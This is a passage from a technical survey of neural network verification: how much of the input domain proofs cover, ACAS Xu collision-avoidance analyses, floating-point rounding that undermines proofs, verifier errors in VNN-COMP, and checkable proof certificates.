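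A proof of local robustness covers a box around one image. The box has a volume, but a tiny one. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the network has 3,072 inputs between 0 and 1. At a radius of 8/255, the largest that VNN-COMP uses for this dataset, each value can vary over an interval no wider than 16/255. The box therefore fills at most

(16/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴

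of the input space. Proving robustness for all 10,000 test images would raise the total to about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁰. A much larger radius would hardly help. Even a box in which every value could vary over 98% of its range would fill only about one part in 10²⁷.

These figures make the proofs look worse than they are, because almost all of the input space is noise. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Suppose we divide the 3,072 values into 1,536 pairs of horizontal neighbours and require only that the two values in each pair differ by at most 0.5. Any fairly smooth photograph passes this test. A pair of random values passes with probability ¾, so a random image passes with probability (¾)¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁹². The volume a proof covers is therefore a poor measure of how many photographs it covers, since a proof could include every smooth photograph in a tiny volume, and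 even one that covered almost the whole space might include no photographs.

For image classifiers, certified accuracy is more informative than the volume of input space covered. If a verifier proves robustness for 66% of the test images, it could probably prove it for about 66% of new photographs from the same source. But no proof covers a new photograph until the verifier proves robustness for that photograph separately.

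Volume is a more useful measure for networks with a handful of inputs, and for these networks proofs can sometimes fill the whole domain.

### Cells with a fallback

One way to cover a domain is to divide it into cells and check each cell separately. The two-sensor robot failed the requirement to stop whenever x₁ is at least 0.5. An analyst could divide that region into 50 square cells with sides of 0.1. If ties go to "stop", the robot meets the requirement throughout 46 of them. In two others it chooses "go" everywhere except along one edge, and the last two contain both classes. The requirement therefore holds on at least 92% of the region, and all the failures are in the other four cells. If the robot's software always stops it when the readings fall in one of those four cells, the combined system meets the requirement everywhere.

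Damour and colleagues designed an ACAS Xu system on this principle in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), replacing most of the original lookup table with neural networks. The table lists advisories at grid points, and neighbouring grid points form the corners of a cell. A cell passes if every advisory the network can give inside it also appears in the table for at least one of its corners. If a cell fails, its table entries go into a small fallback table. During flight, the software first checks whether the current input lies in a failed cell, and runs the network only if it does not.

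A fast but incomplete verifier took about 15 minutes to check the cells. Two complete verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, then took between 48 and 63 hours on the cells it left undecided, which were mostly in the areas where the system orders a turn.

The sizes of the fallback tables give a rough estimate of the proved share, because each failed cell takes 24 bytes to store. For a network of the kind that Katz and colleagues verified, the failed cells took 974 kB, which implies that about 40,600 of the 304,000 cells (13%) failed. Damour and colleagues report about 4 kB for each of the two designs they preferred, which implies that 99.9% of cells passed. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) instead gives 162 kB and 39 kB for the same two designs. At 24 bytes per cell, the proved share would be about 98% and 99.5%.

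The test is looser near the boundaries between advisories. In about 13% of cells, the table gives different advisories at the corners, and the test allows the network to give any of them anywhere in the cell.

All of these shares are also measured on a slice of the domain. The full domain has 36.8 billion cells in five dimensions. Damour and colleagues reduced this to 304,000 by fixing the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second. They argue that these speeds are usually the worst case, since slower aircraft get similar advice, but did not prove it. A slice with fixed speeds has zero volume in the full domain, like the region of property 4. At the rate of their fastest run, checking all 36.8 billion cells would take about 660 years, although verifiers have become much faster since then.

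Christensen and colleagues ran the networks at every grid point instead of using a verifier. They worked with two simplified, open-source versions of the system, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. The first has 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each, and the second has nine networks with 4,053,465 each. In the best designs, the networks matched the original table on at least 97% of points, and a fallback table stored the rest. The combined system therefore agrees with the original table at all 38.6 million grid points.

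This check guarantees nothing about inputs between the grid points, because the points cover none of the input space's volume. But if the software first rounds every input to a grid point, the network can only receive those 38.6 million inputs, and running it on all of them is a proof. The rounding also makes the other aircraft's position, as the network receives it, slightly wrong.

### Measuring the safe volume

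The robot's failed requirement holds on exactly 94% of its region, because the boundary cuts each of the two mixed cells in half. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues study how to calculate such shares and list the safe areas in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. An ordinary verifier returns "violated" whether a network fails in one small corner or across half the region, so its result doesn't help an engineer choose between two networks that both fail.

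An exact method uses a verifier to check whether a box is entirely safe, entirely unsafe or mixed. It halves every mixed box and repeats the check on both halves, then adds up the volumes of the safe boxes. If the boundary slopes, as the robot's does, some boxes always stay mixed, so the process stops only when it reaches the smallest differences the computer can represent.

This counting problem is #P-hard. #P is the class of problems of counting solutions, such as the assignments of true and false that satisfy a formula. Ordinary verification only has to determine whether at least one counterexample exists, which is already NP-complete for ReLU networks. Counting is at least as hard, because the count shows whether there are any counterexamples. Listing the safe areas is at least as hard as counting, because anyone who has the list can add up the volumes. Marzari and colleagues add that,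 unless P = NP, no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee an answer even within a constant factor of the truth.

ε-ProVe replaces the verifier with random samples. It draws 3,500 inputs from a box and records the box as safe if all of them satisfy the property, or unsafe if all of them violate it. Otherwise it halves the box and samples each half. It stops splitting when the sides reach a chosen length ε, and leaves any remaining mixed boxes out of the safe total.

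Suppose that more than a fraction 1 − R of a box violates the property. The chance that n random inputs all miss the violations is then less than Rⁿ. With R = 0.995 and n = 3,500, that is about two in 100 million. A run can record thousands of boxes, and each is another opportunity for a mistake. To be right about all m boxes with probability α, the method needs at least

n = log_R(1 − α^(1/m))

samples per box. For 10,000 boxes and α = 99.9%, this is about 3,200. With 3,500 samples, there is therefore at least a 99.9% chance that no more than 0.5% of any "safe" box is unsafe.

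The method is also guaranteed to find at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of the safe volume, where d is the number of inputs, if that volume divides into boxes with sides of at least kε. It can miss volume near the edges of these boxes because the boxes it records have to line up with a grid of spacing ε.

This guarantee requires 1 − R to be smaller than εᵈ, the volume of the smallest box. Otherwise a small safe box could lie inside a large one whose samples all happen to be violations. With R = 0.995 and the five inputs of ACAS Xu, ε must be more than a third of each input's range. But the formula gives a useful figure only if k is at least 3, which would require safe boxes wider than the domain. The second guarantee is therefore vacuous for ACAS Xu at these settings, although the measured results are good.

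| Network | Inputs | Safe share from ε-ProVe | Time | Comparison | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network A | 2 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% (exact) | 234 min |
| Small network B | 2 | 43.69% | 0.3 s | 44.46% (exact) | 196 min |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59% (sampled) | 0.6 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1, property 2 | 5 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25% (sampled) | 0.6 s |
| ACAS Xu 3.3, property 2 | 5 | 100% | 0.4 s | 100% (sampled) | 0.5 s |

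The sampled comparisons come from a million random inputs. They estimate the share quickly but don't show where the safe areas are.

Property 2 fails on most ACAS Xu networks, but these results suggest that on network 2.1 it fails in less than 1% of the region. On network 3.3, ε-ProVe recorded the whole region as safe after one round of sampling, and a complete verifier confirmed this. Without that confirmation, up to 0.5% of the region could have been unsafe. The method is useful for comparing networks and deciding where to retrain them, but it can't replace a proof.

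### Sequences of decisions

Even if proofs covered the whole input domain for every ACAS Xu property, the aircraft could still collide, because each property concerns only one of the many decisions that a collision depends on.

The one-sensor robot shows why. Its network outputs "stop" at distances up to 3 metres (if ties go to "stop") and "go" beyond that. Suppose the robot must never come closer than 1 metre to an obstacle. If each "go" moves it forward 1 metre and it starts at least 2 metres away, it never comes closer than 2 metres. But if each "go" moves it forward 3 metres, the same network with the same properties can take it from 3.5 metres away to 0.5.

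*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed the 45 ACAS Xu networks together with the motion of the aircraft. Its assumptions favour the system: perfect sensors, pilots or autopilots that follow every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

The method works backwards from collisions, starting with every state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. It divides these states into 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and discards any states in which the network would have given a different advisory. It repeats this until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. In the second case, a complete path leads from a normal starting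 position to a collision.

To make the calculation finite, they round each state to a grid before running the network. The rounding might cause a collision, so they replay each collision without rounding. They make the grid finer and search again if the aircraft miss each other in the replay.

The search usually found real collisions in less than a minute. In one, the system ordered a turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into the path. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −π to π. These two angles are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's range for that input.

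The ten published properties don't rule out any of this. The first four, the only ones that apply to most of the networks, don't specify which way to turn. Property 3, for example, only forbids "clear", so a turn in either direction satisfies it, even one that comes too late. No property relates one advisory to the next.

Bak and Tran proved the system safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and required 3.7 million cases. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision. The proof applies only to the version of the system that rounds its inputs, and it checks for collisions only once per second. The collisions are stronger evidence than the proof because they occur in the original system even under ideal conditions.

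They also ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million encounters. These produced an average of 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude. When the vertical distance was changing, the average was 0.07, so more than nine batches in ten would have had none. Even 150 million simulations missed the most extreme cases. In the simulated collisions with changing vertical distance, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

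### One-step conditions on every state

An engineer can prove safety over an unlimited number of decisions, without following each sequence, by finding a set of safe states that the system never leaves. For the robot that moves 1 metre at a time, this set is all distances of at least 2 metres. If the robot is more than 3 metres away, it moves 1 metre and is still more than 2 metres away. If it is between 2 and 3 metres away, it stays where it is. A robot that starts in the set therefore always stays at a safe distance.

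*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) trains a second network, V, to describe such a set for a given controller. The set contains every state x where V(x) ≤ 0. If h(x) ≤ 0 means that a state is acceptable and f(x) is the next state under the controller, a verifier has to prove two conditions for every x in the state space:

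- if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0
- if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0

The first condition makes every state in the set acceptable, and the second keeps the system inside the set. Each condition involves at most one step, so the verifier can treat V, h and f as parts of one large network and search for a state that breaks the condition. If it finds one, training continues with that state as an example.

The method produced verified networks for nine control tasks with two to six state variables, such as balancing a pole on a cart and steering a robot dog around obstacles. VNN-COMP uses these tasks in its cersyve benchmark. Ladner and colleagues note that most other benchmarks cover only small neighbourhoods around examples or part of the state space.

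Covering every state is easier when the safe set is small. A network V that is positive everywhere has an empty safe set, yet it passes both conditions because no state meets their premises. The safe set tends to shrink during training and sometimes disappears, so a report that the conditions hold over the entire state space needs to include the size of the set where V(x) ≤ 0.

In seven of the nine tasks, the safety constraint or the equations of motion are non-linear, and the researchers replaced them with small networks trained to imitate them. They acknowledge that the networks differ from the real dynamics. The proof covers every state of the approximate system, and applying it to a real robot would require a limit on how much the two systems differ.

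### Safe advisories from a proof about motion

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer start with exact equations of motion in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. Differential dynamic logic is a system for proving statements about programs that control physical objects. Other researchers had already used it to prove that a set of rules for vertical collision avoidance is safe for an unlimited time. In each state, these rules allow any advisory that keeps a safe escape possible.

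Teuber and colleagues turn the rules into a property that the network must satisfy. In every state from which the rules guarantee safety, the network must choose an advisory that the rules allow. The verifier examines single decisions, as it does for the ten ACAS Xu properties. But this property comes from a proof about motion, so if it holds in every such state, the safety guarantee also applies to the network's sequences of decisions, whatever their length.

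The rules contain products and squares of the inputs, but most verifiers accept only linear conditions. The Mosaic method therefore encloses each nonlinear condition between linear pieces and divides the input space into regions that an ordinary verifier can handle. Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, where a simpler way of dividing the space could have produced up to 39 trillion.

The straight pieces can create false counterexamples. When the verifier returns a counterexample, Mosaic finds the surrounding region in which the network is linear and uses an SMT solver to check the exact curved condition there. This check keeps the method complete, and one network passed only after the check had removed its false counterexamples.

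Mosaic was applied to eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. Each network has 270 ReLUs and is used after a different previous advisory. The input domain included relative heights of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and between 6 and 40 seconds until a possible collision.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 21 minutes |
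| Do not descend | Safe | 17 minutes |
| Six advisories to climb or descend at a minimum rate | All unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each |

For each unsafe network, Mosaic listed every region that contains a counterexample. Each network had between 5,259 and 49,428 such regions, but these counts do not show which network is worst, because regions differ in size. In one counterexample, the system has told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then changes the instruction to a descent, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. Engineers can use the list to retrain a network or build a fallback, as they would with failed cells.

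Even the two "safe" results hold only for intruders in level flight. When Teuber and colleagues partially searched cases with climbing and descending intruders, they found counterexamples for these two networks as well. The proofs also leave out every decision in which the network advises "clear of conflict", so they don't cover an aircraft that gets this advice at the wrong moment.

The rules are in one respect a better standard of correctness than the lookup table, because a network that agrees perfectly with a table has the same mistakes. Teuber and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe.

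### The domain as a model of the world

Even a proof that covers every input in its domain depends on someone having defined that domain correctly. For ACAS Xu, this means choosing ranges for a few distances, angles and speeds. For a network that takes camera images, nobody can write inequalities that separate the images the camera might record from noise.

One solution is to put a model of the camera in front of the network. A benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe does this for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. An image generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and produces a picture for the steering network. Together, the two networks have only four inputs, so proofs can cover every combination of their values. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can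 produce, so they would not apply if rain on the lens led to an image outside that set.

Another benchmark uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate how each pixel changes as the camera moves. Its domain has a clear physical meaning but is very small. In a typical query, the camera can move by 0.01 millimetres or turn by 0.00025 degrees.

Aviation regulators expect developers to define the conditions in which a system will work, called its operational design domain. According to Christensen and colleagues, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) uses its concept paper on machine learning to ask for evidence that a model behaves stably throughout this domain, including at its edges and in rare combinations of conditions. EASA does not accept statistical testing alone. The concept paper is in its second issue, and in 2026 EASA opened a consultation on a third,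 which widens the scope from machine learning to AI in general and renumbers the objectives.

A joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing a more detailed standard, AS6983. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues used an early draft to structure a safety argument for ACAS Xu and warned that parts of it might have to change. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming.

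*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets a more specific test of coverage. Developers have to identify how the operating environment can vary and provide evidence for each variation and for their combinations. If ten conditions, such as light level and road surface, each have five settings, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or almost ten million. A list of these combinations is again a decision table, so a tool can check it for gaps, but only among the conditions that someone thought to include. The guidance also requires developers to show that any formal model they use for verification is valid, including its assumptions about the environment.

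A developer can make full coverage easier by choosing a narrower domain. Christensen and colleagues describe two ways to define the domain for collision avoidance, one using only the ranges of the network's inputs and the other adding the weather, the time of day and the pilot's reaction time. They treat the two as equivalent for their purposes and use the first, which makes an exhaustive check possible. In their turning system, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, although the aviation standards allow for speeds of up to 600 knots, about five times as fast. The system can therefore match its table at 100% of the grid points even though nobody has checked encounters between a slow aircraft and a fast one, where Bak and Tran found many of their collisions.

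## Whether the proof holds for the program that runs

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. The program that runs on a robot or an aircraft stores each number to limited precision and rounds after almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function, which may not have the proven property. The verifier can also have bugs that make the proof itself wrong.

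### Rounding and the order of operations

Computers usually store real numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. The 32-bit format that most neural networks use keeps 24, and the 64-bit format keeps 53. With 24 digits, a computer can store every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but the next number it can store is 16,777,218. If it adds 1 to 16,777,216, it rounds the result back to 16,777,216. The order of a sum can therefore change the answer:

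- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the 64-bit format both orders give 1, but the same thing happens at 2⁵³.

Every unit in a network adds up products, and the order in which it adds them can vary. *TAO* (2025) attributes this variation to the way software splits up long sums, merges several operations into one and schedules work across processors. Szász and colleagues say the order also depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

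These differences are usually tiny, so they change the class only near a tie. One of the true rules for the two-sensor robot is that "go" wins whenever x₁ < 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose the robot's program uses 64-bit numbers and receives x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5. The nearest number to 0.6 that the format can store is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ too small, so the stored input meets the rule's condition. The program can calculate the input to h₁ in two orders.

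| | (x₁ + x₂) − 1 | (x₁ − 1) + x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.10000000000000009 | 0.09999999999999998 |
| h₂ | 0.09999999999999998 | 0.09999999999999998 |
| Score of "stop" | 0.20000000000000007 | 0.19999999999999996 |
| Score of "go" | 0.20000000000000001 | 0.20000000000000001 |
| Class | Stop | Go |

The first program breaks a rule that is true of the exact network. A correct proof of the rule would not have prevented this.

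### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact output of the idealised network, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce. If the order of operations varies from run to run, one input can produce several outputs, and a practically sound verifier has to cover them all.

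Careful verifiers that use interval arithmetic allow for their own rounding by rounding each lower limit down and each upper limit up, so the exact result always lies between the two. Szász and colleagues prove that this does not make a verifier practically sound. If the deployed program may carry out a sum in any order, using standard floating-point numbers and any fixed rounding rule, then there are inputs, and an order for the verifier to use, for which the verifier's interval does not contain a result that the program can produce.

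In the sum above, for example, a verifier that calculates (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 never has to round, so its interval contains only the exact answer, 1. The verifier is therefore theoretically sound here. But a program that adds the 1 first gets 0 or 2, depending on its rounding rule, and neither is in the interval. If the verifier had used the program's order, its interval would have run from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218 after adding the 1, and from 0 to 2 at the end, which contains every possible result.

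If the program always adds numbers in the same order, and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rule, interval bounds are practically sound. If the order is unknown or changes, the verifier has to find the order that gives the lowest possible result. Szász and colleagues prove that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, does not always find this order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

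Networks have the same problem because they compute many sums. So do methods such as CROWN, which use interval arithmetic in their last step to evaluate their linear formulas. Szász and colleagues found that none of the verifiers they tested was practically sound.

The researchers do not offer a verifier whose proofs hold for the program that runs, and they expect that such a verifier would need strong assumptions about how the network will run. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, as a promising alternative because its rounding error has a known limit.

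### Allowing for the program's rounding

The most direct response is to verify the program's code. Common file formats for networks, such as ONNX, leave out details like the order of operations, so researchers write the network in a programming language such as C and check it with a general-purpose software verifier.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight such verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. One piece contains the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. At the second input, the denominator is just past 16, where 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16, and the program rounds it up enough to lower the result.

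The benchmark's code examples ranged from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, a verifier gave the correct answer for 11% of them and a wrong answer for 3%, so about one definite answer in five was wrong. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. They did not fully support mathematical functions such as tanh, and supplying code for these functions made little difference. They have improved since Manino and colleagues released an earlier version of the benchmark, but verifiers that do not check the deployed code can handle far larger networks, such as VGG16.

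Another approach verifies the network in exact arithmetic and adds an allowance for rounding. If rounding can change each score by at most δ, a proved margin of more than 2δ guarantees that the program chooses the same class. It is hard to find a δ that holds across a whole region of inputs and is small enough to be useful.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, considers floating-point execution for a fast kind of robustness proof. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much the difference between two classes' scores can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the winning class leads every rival by more than L × ε, every input within distance ε gets the same class. In practice L is usually an overestimate, which leaves a safety margin that might absorb any rounding error.

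A proof for exact arithmetic doesn't always hold for the program that runs. Murray tested three image classifiers with a certifier that other researchers had formally proved correct for exact arithmetic. With 32-bit execution, Murray found false certificates for all three, but only when ε was between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual values of ε, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found none. Murray then altered the networks' constants to make rounding errors far larger. The altered digit classifier was almost as accurate as before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of its 10,000 test images. But 24 of those approvals were false at the usual ε, and the altered CIFAR-10 classifier had 370 false approvals, or 7.9%. An exact-arithmetic certifier cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals, so it is safe for ordinary networks only because their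 rounding errors happen to be small.

Murray's own certifier also requires the lead to exceed a bound on the rounding error at every input within ε. It takes milliseconds per input without a graphics processor, and Murray ran it on a test set of 500,000 cases. It handles networks in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Allowing for rounding lost few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring at higher precision recovered most of them. Murray proved the theory in the Rocq proof assistant, but the program that runs the checks is a separate Python implementation without such a proof.

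Some general verifiers allow for rounding in their bounds. Murray compared the new certifier with one of these, ERAN, on five image classifiers. With 32-bit numbers, ERAN's allowance was so large that ERAN lost most of its certificates on most of the classifiers, and it was more than ten times slower. Even with this allowance, ERAN's guarantee depends on the order of operations. Szász and colleagues show that DeepPoly and DeepZ, two methods that ERAN uses, can miss outputs when the deployed program adds numbers in a different order.

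### What counts as a counterexample

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. An input may violate a property in the verifier's arithmetic but satisfy it when another program runs the network. VNN-COMP used to accept counterexamples that broke the query's constraints by up to a small fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the question, because relaxing the constraints can make a true property false. One tool could then correctly prove the original property while another correctly found a violation of the relaxed one.

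Suppose the two-sensor robot must stop whenever x₁ is at least 0.60001 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest margin in this region is 0.00002, so the property is true. At x₁ = 0.59995 the robot chooses "go", but that input is 0.00006 outside the region. A verifier with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs would still count it as a counterexample.

Since 2026, the competition has allowed no tolerance on inputs. The organisers run each submitted input through a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and check the outputs.

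| Input | Outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the region | Any | Not a valid counterexample |
| Inside the region | Violate the property exactly | Valid, and overrules any tool that reported a proof |
| Inside the region | Within 10⁻⁴ of violating the property | Full points, but does not overrule a proof |

At x₁ = 0.60001, for example, "stop" leads by only 0.00002, so a tool that submits this input gets full points. A tool that proved the property keeps its points too, and the property does not count as violated.

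The rule makes the competition's decisions repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't settle every borderline case. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so an input very close to a class boundary might violate the property in ONNX Runtime but satisfy it in exact arithmetic, or the reverse.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

In the regular track of the 2026 competition, the organisers rejected at least one answer from eight of the 13 tools. They counted false proofs together with missing or invalid counterexamples.

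| Tool | Correct answers | Incorrect or missing counterexample | Where the errors occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 errors on the text filters |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | Text filters (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | Text filters (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | Distribution shifts (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
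| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's errors are probably the least dangerous, even though its total looks the worst. Its developer traced them to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for submission, which made the counterexamples invalid. On ACAS Xu, for instance, where 47 properties really fail, Agate was penalised 46 times. This bug causes false alarms or invalidates the evidence for real ones, whereas a false proof could lead people to put an unsafe network into service.

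SobolBox can give false proofs by design. It samples inputs, searches for the smallest and largest outputs, and reports a proof if the ones it finds satisfy the property. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, because the search can miss a more extreme output.

The count of errors is only a minimum, because when tools disagree, the organisers accept the proof unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 competition in which Marabou reported proofs for every query about a set of vision transformers, and no other tool could find a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. ACT's unmatched proofs for vision transformers in 2026 raise the same concern.

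### Tests with known answers

Zhou and colleagues trained networks to contain known counterexamples. They generated random inputs, chose a nearby point for half of them, and trained the network to misclassify that point by a very small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept a planted counterexample only if strong attacks failed to find it, and ended up with 206 across 26 small networks. Any tool that claims to prove there is no counterexample near one of the corresponding 206 inputs must have a bug.

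The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. On one network with nine planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported false proofs for all nine when they split on activations. The error came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. The network contained an average pooling layer, which slides a window across the image and averages the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when it didn't. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's false proofs concerned transformers and a network with tanh activations. Marabou's developers suspected the interaction with the Gurobi solver but had not found the exact cause.

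The two tools made the same mistake because they shared a library. If verifiers share code, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

A test like this also works better if developers can't guess the answers. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench property in the 2025 competition had a counterexample. A tool could therefore have avoided errors by never reporting a proof. The 2026 version has 60 queries on two networks, and five tools each proved 14 of them.

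SAT ReLU, the other benchmark with known answers, encodes logical formulas as networks, much as the NP-hardness proof does. Edoardo Manino made it by generating 50 formulas that have solutions and 50 that don't, with up to 100 variables each. Every network has one hidden layer and two outputs. When all the inputs are 0 or 1, the first output reaches 1 exactly when the formula is true. The second output is positive whenever an input lies strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample is an input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so one exists only if the formula has a solution.

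α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 queries correctly. SuperSimple's 14 errors and CORA's single error all occurred on formulas that have solutions. Counterexamples in these networks exist only at exact corners of the input region, which leaves no room for rounding and may explain some of the errors.

Both benchmarks can reveal bugs in a verifier but can't show that it has none. The faulty pooling code gave correct results for any network whose pooling stride equaled its window width, so only a test where the two differed could expose the bug.

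### Proof certificates

A stronger safeguard is to check each proof separately. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that proving a whole verifier correct would be close to infeasible because mature verifiers are large, complex programs. The verifier can instead write out its reasoning as a certificate, and a much simpler program, the proof checker, can confirm each step, so only the checker has to be trustworthy.

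If a property is false, the certificate is the counterexample, which anyone can run through the network. If it is true, the certificate is usually a tree. Each fork splits on one ReLU, and each leaf holds a list of weights that proves that branch contains no counterexample.

For example, take the requirement that the two-sensor robot stop whenever x₁ is at least 0.8. Throughout this region h₃ is off, so "go" scores 0.2 and a counterexample needs h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.2. Linear bounds prove the property without splitting, but a verifier that split on h₁ could produce a certificate with two leaves:

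- If h₁ is on, it equals x₁ + x₂ − 1. Since h₂ is at least x₁ − x₂, h₁ + h₂ is at least 2x₁ − 1, and therefore at least 0.6.
- If h₁ is off, it equals 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Then x₂ is at most 1 − x₁, so h₂ is at least 2x₁ − 1, which is again at least 0.6.

Both leaves contradict h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.2. To prove this, the checker multiplies each inequality by its weight and adds the results. Here the inequality x₁ ≥ 0.8 has a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 1. The variables cancel, leaving 0.6 ≤ 0.2, which is false.

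In general, the inequalities at a leaf have the form Ax ≤ b, where x stands for all the variables. The certificate gives a list of weights λ, and the checker confirms that

λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0

Together these imply that 0 is at most a negative number, so no x can satisfy all the inequalities. The list of weights is called a Farkas certificate. Finding the weights requires a linear programming solver, but checking them requires only multiplication, addition and comparison.

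The checker works through the tree as follows:

1. It writes down the inequalities for the network, the input region and a violation of the property.
2. At each fork, it confirms that one branch assumes a ReLU is on and the other assumes that the same ReLU is off. Every input satisfies at least one of these, so the branches cover the region.
3. At each leaf, it confirms that the weights produce a contradiction.

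If a branch is missing or a leaf fails, the checker rejects the proof. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that this catches false proofs caused by rounding errors in the verifier, because such a proof will fail at some leaf. The checker also needs to take its inequalities from the network file, because if it took them from the verifier, it could approve a correct proof about the wrong network.

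A checker can avoid rounding by storing numbers as exact fractions. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time to check a leaf then grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero entries in A and the length of the fractions. Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point numbers instead, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes, so it can make rounding errors. Researchers have also written a checker in Imandra, a language in which they could both run the checker and prove it correct.

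The main obstacle is proof size. A proof needs a leaf for every branch, so it can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out. No method can guarantee short proofs for all true properties unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt.

Many proofs contain unnecessary steps. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method for removing facts that the verifier derived during its search but that weren't used to reach the final contradictions. The best version of the method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

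*PICID* (2025) extends Marabou to write its proofs in Alethe, a standard format that existing checkers can read. More than 99% of its proofs passed their checks. Any proof that fails its check should count as "unknown", whatever the reason. PICID's developers knew of only one formally verified checker for neural network proofs, and it lacked basic optimisations, which restricted it to small networks.

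*TorchLean* (2026) takes a similar approach inside Lean, a proof assistant. Outside solvers can use any method to find bounds, and Lean checks the bounds before accepting a theorem about the network. TorchLean uses the same description of the network to run and verify it, which removes the risk of errors from converting one description into another.

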